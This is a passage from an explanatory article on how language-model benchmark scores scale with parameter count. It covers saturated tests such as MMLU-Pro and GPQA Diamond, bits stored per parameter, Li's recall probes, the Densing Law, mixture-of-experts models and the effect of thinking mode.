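On SuperGPQA, every step up in model size brings a gain clearly larger than chance would explain. The same is true on MMLU-Pro, except for the step from 27B to 122B. On GPQA Diamond, no single step brings a clear gain, and the smallest model that clearly beats the 4B model is the 27B, with a gain of 9.3 ± 3.9. These standard errors are somewhat too large, because the two models being compared answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. Comparing them question by question would be more precise, but that requires each model's individual answers, which developers rarely publish.

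Models from different families can score about the same even when one is far larger. Intern-S2-Preview scores 88% on MMLU-Pro, while OpenEvals lists 87.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6T parameters, about 44 times as many. The standard error of the difference is 0.4 points, so the half-point gap is too small to rank the two models.

Scores also vary with how evaluators run a test, and estimates of sampling error don't include this variation. OpenEvals lists GPT-OSS-20B at 73.6% on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen reported 74.8% for the same model. This 1.2-point difference is as large as the gain from scaling Qwen3.5 from 122B to 397B parameters.

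### Retiring saturated tests

Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score too close to its ceiling to be told apart. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, for example, the top three models on September 1, 2026, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored between 94.70% and 95.45%, a difference of one or two questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

Artificial Analysis had reached the same point with MMLU-Pro months earlier. The version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that it removed MMLU-Pro from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests, in version 4.0 in January 2026, along with a competition mathematics test and a programming test. It replaced them with AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall; GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and spreadsheets for realistic office tasks; and CritPt, a set of unpublished research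 problems in physics. The highest index score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported, because the new tests were harder.

GPQA Diamond stayed in the index until version 4.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced its removal on September 4, describing it as an exceptional test that models had saturated. The current version, 5.0.1, contains no multiple-choice tests. Its general knowledge category consists of AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, 1,000 open-answer questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge.

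MMLU-Pro is saturated only for large models. Qwen3.5 scores rise by 40 points between 0.8B and 9B parameters, which is more than 60 times the standard error of the difference. The test therefore remains useful for comparing models small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

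## Why recalling facts takes parameters

A capable model can work out the answer to a chemistry problem from general principles, but not the year a particular museum opened. If the year is not in the prompt and the model has no search tool, the answer has to come from the weights. Each fact stored this way takes up some of the weights' limited capacity, so recall should depend more closely on parameter count than reasoning does.

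Information theory measures the space that a fact needs in bits. A fact with M equally likely values takes log₂ M bits. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of a founding year. General knowledge might narrow the year to somewhere between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 possibilities, or 9 bits. Better training cannot shrink those 9 bits, so the number of facts sets a minimum size for the model:

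Parameters ≥ (number of facts × bits per fact) / (bits stored per parameter)

Skills such as arithmetic differ from factual recall because one procedure covers any number of cases. A better training method can fit the same procedure into fewer parameters.

### How much one parameter can store

Nobody can count the facts in ordinary training text, so *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. The values were independent, so a model could not infer one from another. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, or 16 bits of information, and the attributes together came to 47.6 bits per person. The biographies used 50 sentence templates for each attribute, so the same facts appeared in many wordings.

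Allen-Zhu and Li then measured the loss only on the words that carried facts. A model that gives the right birth city a probability of 100% has stored all 7.6 bits of that fact, and one that gives each of the 200 cities the same probability has stored none. For a model with P parameters that has learned all N people perfectly, the number of bits per parameter is:

Capacity ratio = N × (log₂(N₀ / N) + 47.6) / P

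N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and the logarithm gives the bits needed to specify which of them occur. With 10 million people, each person takes 4 + 47.6 = 51.6 bits, and the whole set takes 516 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 258 million parameters to store it.

The models used a slightly modified GPT-2 architecture and had between 1M and 0.5B parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models at every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could use the facts they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

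*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. The probability a trained model gives a string determines how many bits it takes to encode the string using the model. For example, if the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, the string takes 1 bit per token, or 64 bits in total, so the model has memorised the other 640.

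Morris and colleagues trained models of about 100K to 20M parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The total amount memorised rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9M parameters held about 25M bits, equivalent to some 36,000 strings. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to store the strings. These figures are lower bounds, because training does not always find the best possible weights.

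The two results probably differ because the biography models also had to learn English sentences, which did not count towards their 2 bits, while the other models had only the strings to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Its smallest model stored about 4,900 bits, which implies that it had only several thousand parameters. Storage still grew roughly in proportion to size, as in the other two experiments, but the amount per parameter depends on the set-up.

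### What a real model can hold

A 1B model that stores 2 bits per parameter can hold 2B bits, or about 222 million founding years at 9 bits each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 400 million. Both figures assume that the model stores nothing else, not even the grammar it needs to understand the question. In several experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, the limit falls quickly under less favourable conditions.

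| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Most founding years in a 1B model |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, trained to the limit | 3.6 | 400 million |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 222 million |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 111 million |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, weights then compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 78 million |
| Facts seen 100 times among mostly useless data | about 0.05 | about 6 million |

For the last row, only an eighth of the training tokens described the people Allen-Zhu and Li tested the model on. The rest described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. This cut storage of the useful facts by a factor of 20. When each useful biography began with a special token, storage fell by only a factor of two, apparently because the model learned which text was worth remembering. Filler that repeated the same few facts did not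 reduce storage.

Real training text contains a lot of similarly useless data, and many facts appear in it fewer than 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a 7B model can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. But Li's test includes more than 500 questions from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, that Qwen2.5-7B could not answer.

Extra parameters help even though real models fall far short of the limit. When facts appeared only 100 times, a model with twice the parameters still learned about twice as much from the same text, although neither model reached 2 bits per parameter. Li also cites work by Chang and colleagues in which 7B models acquired facts much more effectively than 1B models. A larger model therefore seems to learn more from each mention of a fact, as well as having more room for facts.

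### Why recall grows with the logarithm of size

A model's storage capacity grows in direct proportion to its parameter count, but scores on recall tests tend to rise by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Both hold because some facts appear in text far more often than others. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 15T tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29B bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, so it can retain only a tiny part of its training text. Facts that appear often are the most likely to be retained.

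Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r. Suppose that a billion facts follow the same law and that a model learns the most common ones first.

| Facts stored | Share of all facts | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 46% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 57% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 68% |
| 10 million | 1% | 78% |
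| 100 million | 10% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

If a test samples facts in proportion to how often people mention them, each tenfold increase in storage adds about 11 points to the score. If it samples all billion facts equally, the score stays close to zero until the model is very large, then rises sharply. The logarithmic relation therefore depends on the choice of questions as well as on the model. Li attributes it to the number of facts above a given frequency, which he says grows logarithmically as the cutoff falls. Under Zipf's law, the share of all mentions that those facts account for grows logarithmically, but the number of facts grows much faster.

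Li's second explanation is better. If a test has groups of questions that range from famous to very obscure facts, accuracy on each group follows an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy on group i = Lᵢ / (1 + e^(−kᵢ(log N − mᵢ)))

Here Lᵢ is the highest accuracy on the group, kᵢ is the steepness of the curve, and mᵢ is the logarithm of the model size at which accuracy reaches half of Lᵢ. Groups of more obscure facts have larger mᵢ. As models grow, one curve levels off while the next is rising, so the average of all the groups is close to a straight line.

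Some direct evidence links recall to frequency. For 78 of Li's questions about places and institutions, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.77 with the logarithm of English Wikipedia page views. For 345 computer scientists, recognition had a rank correlation of 0.58 with citations. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, but many with more than 10,000 citations were below 25%. Li did not measure how many documents state each fact, and page views and citations are only rough substitutes for that number.

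### The Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li, of Pine AI, designed the probes to measure recall with as little reasoning as possible. The 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Li set the tiers with six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest model that answers it correctly, and tier 7 holds those that all six missed. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model answered them correctly and a larger one missed them.

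| Tier | First model to answer correctly | Parameters | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5B | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6B | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen3-32B | 32B | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen3-235B | 235B | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1T | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | none of the six | – | 2.2 |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, nearly all of them easy. About 82% of its suggestions fell into the first two tiers even when it was prompted for harder ones, because a model cannot write questions about facts it has not learned. Most of the harder questions came from Wikidata and from databases of scientific publications. A typical one names a computer scientist and asks for their research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by calculation, and also excluded machine learning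 researchers, because training data contains an unusually large amount of text about them.

A second model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, and an answer that gives the right research field without a supporting detail earns half a point. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores. After the tests, Li removed 89 questions, mostly because two researchers shared a name or a place name was ambiguous, which left 1,311.

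Li fitted a log-linear relation to 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with 135M to 1.6T parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, or about 4.8 per doubling. The intercept implied by Li's published size estimates is about 24%, so with N in billions of parameters:

Accuracy ≈ 24% + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

The formula gives 24% for a 1B model, 40% for 10B, 56% for 100B and 72% for 1T. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). When Li left each model out of the fit in turn and estimated its size from its score, the estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and a factor of three for 86%.

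MMLU-Pro scores flatten among large models, but Li's test has harder tiers that can separate models after they answer most of the easier questions correctly. Tier 1 separates only the smallest models, tiers 3 and 4 separate most of the others, and few open-weight models score well on tier 6. The 15.9 points are the average of the seven slopes in the table, so a test with more questions from tiers 3 and 4 would show a steeper rise.

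Part of this pattern comes from how Li selected the questions. Li sorted them into tiers using models of known size and kept only those that fitted the expected order, which favours a close relation with size. Li also excluded some models from the fit because they refused too often or because post-training seemed to have damaged them. But only five of the 93 models in the fit helped set the tiers, and the selection did not guarantee that the other 88 would fall near the same line.

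Reasoning in writing helped much less than it does on many other tests. Across 30 pairs of results with and without thinking mode, the average gain was 2.3 points, and only 18 pairs showed an improvement. Individual results ranged from a gain of 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li attributes most of the losses to more frequent refusals. The gains were largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7. This fits the storage argument, since reasoning can help a model find a date it has stored but cannot supply one it has not.

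### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, different questions can pass through different sub-networks, so one expert can hold facts that the others lack. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by replacing a standard part of each layer with 32 small experts. Their model used 8.8% of its parameters for any one token, yet a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much per total parameter when facts appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 times as much when they appeared 100 times.

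The facts must be spread over experts that are inactive for most tokens. If only the active parameters stored facts, a model that stores about 1.5 bits (2 / 1.3) per total parameter would have to store about 17 bits per active parameter, which is more than a 16-bit weight can hold.

Published models show the same pattern less sharply. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's fit, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explained 41%. The two counts tend to rise together, so a sample of 41 models can't fully separate their effects. Still, these results are consistent with the controlled experiment, and total parameters predict how much a model can recall better than active parameters do.

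The evidence on reasoning is more indirect. Mixture-of-experts models usually perform worse overall than dense models of the same total size, and Allen-Zhu and Li argue that storage is not the reason. So a likely cause is that these models do less computation per token, but their experiments did not test reasoning.

The Qwen3.5 scores suggest that total and active parameter counts both matter on tests that mix knowledge with reasoning. The 35B-A3B model does slightly worse than the dense 27B model on most of these tests, so total size cannot be the only factor. But it also scores 6 points above the dense 4B model on MMLU-Pro and more than 10 points above it on SuperGPQA with only 3B active parameters, so active size cannot be the only factor either.

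### Other tests of recall

Li also compared published scores on standard tests with model size. Developers report different tests for different models, so for each test Li recalculated the fit for the probes using only the models with a published score on that test.

| Test | Models | R² with size | R² of the probes on the same models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
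| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Size predicts scores best on SimpleQA, which tests almost nothing but recall, and worst on GPQA Diamond, where many questions take several steps of reasoning. Part of the difference comes from release dates, because newer models score higher than older ones of the same size on the reasoning tests but about the same on recall. The SimpleQA result is also based on only ten models, those whose developers chose to publish a score.

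Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual recall, with a chart of accuracy against total parameters, and the firm still publishes one for open-weight models. In the launch results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B had weak recall for its general ability. It did well on the firm's general index, but its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was similar to Claude 4.5 Haiku's 16%.

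Jackson and colleagues placed Llama 3.1 405B among the models with lower accuracy that make few false statements, so its high net score at launch may not be an effect of its size. Leaked questions do not seem to distort scores on the current version. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the public and private questions, and the averages differed by 0.2 points.

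All these tests measure only the facts their designers thought to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead asks models to list everything they know about a subject. The benchmark has 10,000 subjects, chosen at random from Wikipedia articles that met certain conditions, such as a minimum length. The main tests used 500. The model returns short statements, each with a subject, a relation and a value, and a second model checks them against the Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents.

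Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model's list covers. The final score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest F1, 0.452, with a precision of 64% and a recall of 35%. No model had a higher recall, so the test is far from saturated. For the ten open-weight models among the 20 tested, the correlation between F1 and the logarithm of total parameter count was 0.81, which gives an R² of about 0.66. This is a looser relation than Li found, but Giordano and Razniewski did not pick the facts by checking which models knew them.

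Gemma 3 scored 0.093 with 4B parameters, 0.203 with 12B and 0.224 with 27B, so most of the gain came between 4B and 12B. Llama 4 Scout scored only 0.119 despite having 109B parameters. It is also an outlier in Li's test, where it got the score the fitted line predicts for an 18B model. That is close to its 17B active parameters, but total parameter count predicts scores better across the other mixture-of-experts models.

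Weak training on facts seems a likelier explanation for Llama 4 Scout's low score than Li's suggestion that the model refuses too many questions. In Giordano and Razniewski's results, it made statements about 91 of 100 subjects that do not exist, compared with 22 for GPT-5.4. The prompt explains part of the low score, since F1 rose from 0.114 to 0.198 when the prompt first asked which relations apply to the subject and then asked for each value separately. Even the higher score is about the level of a model with a ninth of its parameters.

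F1 also depends on how much a model writes. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.286 at low reasoning effort to 0.438 at high effort, mainly because it listed about twice as many statements and left fewer subjects blank. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the effort setting changed F1 by no more than about 0.03. Across all 20 models, the number of statements had almost no correlation with F1, so longer lists cannot explain the overall relation between F1 and model size.

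### More parameters or more training data

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training tokens. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji et al., 2025) tested whether the best choice is the same for knowledge and for code, which was used as a stand-in for reasoning. The smallest budget tested was 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is enough to train a 100M-parameter model on 10B tokens, a 200M model on 5B or a 400M model on 2.5B, by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D.

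The researchers trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets, up to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and measured their loss on the correct answers to test questions. In all, the models ranged from 40M to 8B parameters. At a fixed budget, the plot of loss against model size is U-shaped, because very small models lack capacity and very large ones see too little data. The bottom of the curve marks the best model size at that budget for the skill being tested.

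Roberts and colleagues found that, for a given compute budget, the best models for knowledge questions were larger and trained on fewer tokens than the usual scaling law recommends, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more. The difference on knowledge questions was clearest at the smaller budgets. The researchers formed their hypothesis on nine datasets and confirmed it on ten others. The knowledge questions came from sources such as TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the MMLU subjects that depend on prior knowledge, and the code tests included HumanEval and SWE-bench.

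With training compute held fixed, doubling the parameter count halves the number of training tokens, so the model sees each fact half as often on average. The biography experiments showed that repetition matters a great deal for recall. Yet over part of the size range, larger models gained more on knowledge questions from the extra capacity than they lost from the reduced repetition.

The training data could have caused the difference, because 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of factual data from 22% to 85% and the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%. The best model size rose with the share of relevant data for both knowledge and code, but it rose faster for knowledge. At equal shares, the best size was still larger for knowledge. The two best sizes matched only when the data contained about 2.1 times as much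 code as factual text.

Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. Their code results hint at the same effect, since tests covering more programming languages favoured larger models than Python-only tests did. Less common languages may behave like rare facts because a model has to memorise their commands and library names, but the study was not designed to test this.

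Code is also an imperfect proxy for reasoning, and the difference could be larger or smaller for mathematics or logic. Roberts and colleagues varied the data mixture only at the smallest compute budget, because repeating the experiment at all nine budgets would have meant training more than 1,000 larger models. Their largest budget was about 1/28 of the compute Ai2 used for Olmicro 2.7B, so the results may not apply to small models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

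## Why newer models score higher at the same size

GPT-3, with 175B parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. Five years later, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored more than 50% with about 1/300 as many parameters. No curve based on parameter count alone can fit both models. At the same size, newer models score much higher than older ones on tests that involve reasoning, but about the same on tests of obscure facts.

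### Drift at a fixed size

Li measured these gains by fitting the published scores of open-weight models to size and release date together:

Score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

Here β₁ is the number of points a tenfold increase in parameters adds, and β₂, the drift, is the number of points models gain each month at a fixed size.

| Test | Models | R² with size alone | Drift per month | Drift per year |
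|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 | +23.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 | +9.8 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 | +7.0 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 | +0.4 |
| Li's recall probes | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 | +1.1 |

Size predicts scores worst on the tests where scores at a given size rise fastest over time. On GPQA Diamond, two models of the same size released a year apart would differ by about 24 points, twice the gap between Qwen3.5-4B and the 397B model of the same family.

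These rates are rough, partly because the samples are small. Many of the newer scores also come from thinking mode, which older models did not have. Scores cannot keep rising linearly for long, because each benchmark has a ceiling. MMLU scores may be rising more slowly than GPQA scores partly because good models were already close to the MMLU ceiling.

Progress also differs between developers. In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) tested models on questions from cybersecurity certification exams. Qwen3-14B and the 24B Mistral Small 3.1 came close to the older Llama 3.1 405B, which is 29 and 17 times their size, respectively. But Llama 4 did no better than Llama 3, and Gemma 3 had a lower average than Gemma 2. Keppler and colleagues attribute these differences to training data but did not test this. The questions came from public websites where exam candidates share them,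 so some models may have seen them in training.

### The Densing Law

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest turned the trend into a law. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, start from a model's effective size, the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to match its score. They then define:

Density = effective size / actual size

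A 4B model that does as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

To estimate effective size, Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models with 5M to 0.8B parameters, each on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. As in the ladder experiment, they first predicted loss and then converted it into a score. The reference models mostly scored near chance, so Xiao and colleagues fitted the second step to larger, fully trained models from their own MiniCPM-3 series. Running both steps backwards converts any score into an effective size, assuming the reference model trained on 1T tokens.

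They did this for 29 open-weight base models released since Llama 1 in February 2023, using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, while Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues then took the highest density achieved by each date and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

With t in days, A is about 0.0073, so the record doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 days, or 95 days (3.1 months). The better-known figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding A to 0.007, and Li uses 3.5 months. On MMLU alone, the doubling time was about 144 days before ChatGPT's release and 95 days afterward.

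The law appears to fit closely, with an R² of about 0.91, but it describes only the record holders, so it does not predict what a typical new model will achieve. It also relies on estimates of how models with 10B or more parameters would perform after training on 1T tokens. This is a long extrapolation from the largest reference model, which had 0.8B parameters and trained on at most 50B tokens.

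Scores flatten near the top of a test, so a small difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in effective size. Above 27B parameters, the Qwen3.5 models gain only about 0.4 points on MMLU-Pro per doubling of size. At that rate, a training improvement that adds one point would count as a nearly fivefold increase in effective size.

Benjamin and Lawrence, who checked Li's work in the 2026 post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, add that the law doesn't account for obvious alternative explanations. In particular, they ask why it uses parameter count instead of training compute. If developers use more compute to train small models each year, density will rise even if training methods stay the same.

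The pace is also hard to believe over longer periods, since doubling every 3.3 months would multiply density by nearly 2,000 in three years. Li illustrates the law with a 7B model from 2026 that matches a 70B model from 2023 on MMLU, but a tenfold gain in three years means a doubling only every 11 months. There is good evidence that density is rising, but not for the exact rate.

### The test on factual recall

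Li tested whether the law also holds for facts. In the joint fit for the recall probes, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 14.9 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. If density doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size would rise as much in that time as they would from doubling the parameters, or about 1.29 points a month (4.5 / 3.5).

Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual rise was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). Even at the top of that range, density for facts would double only about every 14 months.

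Benjamin and Lawrence, who criticize Li's paper harshly, reran its analysis on an earlier version of the data and found ambiguous questions, wrong answers and a mismatch between the paper and its code. The finding about time still held. In that version, the scores of 96 models drifted by −0.10 points a month, compared with a predicted 1.17. Benjamin and Lawrence then gave each developer, and later each model family, its own starting level, removed the thinking versions, and dropped the open-weight models that Li had used to sort the questions. The drift stayed within 0.4 points of zero throughout.

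The earlier version also makes it less likely that refusals explain the flat trend. Li's current scoring counts refusals as wrong answers, so more frequent refusals could hide an improvement in knowledge. The earlier scoring favoured cautious models by deducting a point for a wrong answer but nothing for a refusal, and it also showed no improvement.

Li says that this result falsifies the Densing Law. Benjamin and Lawrence disagree, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover recall of rare facts. This second reading is fairer, since only one of the five tests behind the law, MMLU, draws mainly on knowledge, and it asks about much more common facts than Li does. But Li's result does refute the broader claim that a small new model can replace a large old one at everything.

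Limited storage does not fully explain why recall has stayed flat. Real models store far less than their limit, and they store more when they see each fact more often. Newer models train on many more tokens, so they could have learned more facts. Perhaps most of the extra tokens were code, mathematics and common knowledge, which would do little to improve recall of obscure facts. Nobody has tested this explanation on the models in Li's sample.

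### Two 4B models from successive generations

Qwen3-4B-2507 and Qwen3.5-4B have roughly the same number of parameters and came out about seven months apart. *Qwen3.5 small models* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compares them on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and AA-Omniscience. The first three rows of the table are Qwen's own results, and all the scores were measured with the models writing out their reasoning.

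| Measure | Qwen3-4B-2507 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 74.0% | 79.1% |
| SuperGPQA | 47.8% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.8% | 76.2% |
| Intelligence Index | 18 | 27 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 84% | 80% |
| AA-Omniscience net score | −61 | −57 |

Between 4B and 30B, Qwen3 gained 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro per doubling of parameter count, so Qwen3.5-4B's lead of 5.1 points over Qwen3-4B equals about 2.1 doublings. By this measure, Qwen3.5-4B performs like a Qwen3 model of about 18B. That is close to the fourfold gain that the Densing Law predicts over seven months, but the match is partly luck. The same calculation gives about 13B on SuperGPQA and 63B on GPQA Diamond, and it treats mixture-of-experts models as dense.

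Recall shows no similar gain. On AA-Omniscience, Qwen3.5-9B has an accuracy of 14.7%, which exceeds the 4B model's by 1.6 points per doubling of parameter count. At that rate, if the new 4B model matched the recall of an older 18B model, it would be about 3.5 points more accurate than the older 4B model. The actual gain was 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. The net score improved by 4 points only because the new model gave fewer wrong answers.

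Among small Qwen models, the newer generation's lead on the Intelligence Index grows with size. The 0.8B model leads Qwen3-0.6B by 2.5 points, the 2B leads Qwen3-1.7B by 3, the 4B leads the older 4B by 9, and the 9B leads Qwen3-VL-8B by 15. The pairs other than the 4B models are less well matched, because the newer models are slightly larger and Qwen3-VL-8B was built for images as well as text. Still, the newer training seems to have helped the smallest models least.

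### A 30B model that beat one four times its size

A model from November 2026 shows the same split within a single set of results. Sakana AI (2026) built Namazu Small by continuing the pretraining of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano base model, which has 30B total parameters and about 3B active, and then doing its own post-training. It compared Namazu Small with NVIDIA's post-trained Nano and the 120B Nemotron 3 Super on 25 tests, with all three models reasoning in writing.

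*Sakana's 30B Namazu Small Beats Nvidia's 120B Nemotron Super on 25 Benchmarks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Namazu Small averaged 60.1 over all 25 tests, compared with 56.2 for Super and 50.2 for Nano. Averages for the three groups of tests, calculated from Sakana's table, show where the lead comes from.

| Tests | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | Namazu Small (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) |
|---|---|---|---|
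| Web search (9 tests) | 49.3 | 59.9 | 54.6 |
| Supplied documents and instructions (8 tests) | 53.9 | 67.1 | 56.4 |
| Knowledge (8 tests) | 47.6 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 9.1 | 6.8 | 18.1 |
| Japanese SimpleQA | 9.2 | 8.0 | 24.9 |

Namazu Small outscores Super when it can look up the answer or read it in a document. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, it scored 73.5 to Super's 36.1. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA that the models answered from memory, it scored well below half Super's score. Sakana AI acknowledges that performance on internal knowledge "did not improve much".

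The comparison with Nano is more informative because both models started from the same base. Different training after that point raised the web search average by more than 10 points, but the new model did slightly worse on the two SimpleQA tests. The drop from 9.1 to 6.8 is small enough that chance could explain it.

One knowledge result seems to contradict this. Namazu Small scored 44.8 on AA-Omniscience, and Super scored 32.5. Sakana does not specify which of the test's measures it used. The measure seems unlikely to be accuracy, given how little Namazu Small recalls on the other tests. If it is how often a model avoids false statements, a model that declines to answer more often would score higher without recalling more facts.

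### More tokens for each parameter

Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama 1 on up to 1.4T tokens and Llama 3 on 15T. The largest models in each generation's first release, with 65B and 70B parameters, received about 22 and 214 tokens per parameter, respectively. NVIDIA trained the base model behind Namazu Small on 25T tokens, or more than 800 per parameter, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

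The MMLU formula from the ladder experiment predicts an accuracy of 43% for a 7B model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 140B tokens. With 100 times as many tokens, the prediction rises to 54%. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need about 40B parameters, almost six times as many, to reach the same score.

Training the 7B model on 14T tokens takes about three times as many operations as training the 40B model on 800B tokens. Developers accept the extra compute because they train a model once but run it many times, and a 7B model takes much less compute to run than a 40B model. The calculation uses rounded constants and goes beyond the token ratios in the original experiment, so the sizes are approximate.

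More tokens cannot be the whole explanation, since Olmicro 2.7B matched SmolLM3 with less than half as many.

### Distillation

A model's mistakes sometimes show evidence of distillation. Li looked at obscure questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. For models from different developers, the typical share was zero. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36% to 50% of such errors with each of GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max. Li suggests that Baidu trained it heavily on text generated by several other models. Many of these comparisons rest on a few dozen questions or fewer, so they don't prove distillation.

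The effect of distillation on scores at a given size is less clear. Xiao and colleagues compared several distilled or pruned models with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than its parent. The small Llama 3.2 models, a 4B version of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 2B all had lower densities. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers did not train these models for long enough.

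A distilled 2B model could have a lower density than its 27B parent and still beat a 2B model trained on ordinary text, so the lower density does not show that distillation fails. Testing distillation requires comparing two models of the same size, one distilled and one trained on ordinary text. Without such pairs, nobody can separate the effect of distillation from the effects of data and training length in published models.

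### What thinking mode adds

Thinking mode raises scores without changing the weights at all, so its effect is easier to measure.

| Comparison | Without thinking | With thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B on MMLU-Pro | 29.7 | 42.3 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B on MMLU-Pro | 55.3 | 66.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 on MMLU-Pro | 69.6 | 74.0 | +4.4 |
| Li's recall probes, 30 pairs | – | – | +2.3 on average |

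The third row compares two separate releases, one trained to answer directly and one trained to think first, so training differences may account for part of the gap. The smaller gain at 4B may also reflect the higher starting score, which leaves fewer errors to fix.

Models vary widely around the average on the recall probes, partly because of how they were scored. After Benjamin and Lawrence corrected the earlier scores, the gap between the thinking and direct versions of most leading models shrank, but Grok-4.20 still did much better with thinking.

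Thinking mode probably accounts for part of the drift on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, since published scores increasingly include it. It cannot explain the Densing Law, which covers only base models up to 2024. It also doesn't fully explain the Qwen comparison, because both 4B models use it. But Qwen3.5-4B produces longer reasoning than its predecessor, which may contribute to its lead.

A small new model therefore uses more compute than its size suggests. Artificial Analysis counted about 240M output tokens for Qwen3.5-4B over the Intelligence Index, compared with 98M for the 27B model and 86M for the 397B one. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the 4B model used more than a third as much compute as the 27B model to write its answers, and about two-thirds as much as the 397B model, which has only 17B active parameters.

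### Whether newer models are just better prepared

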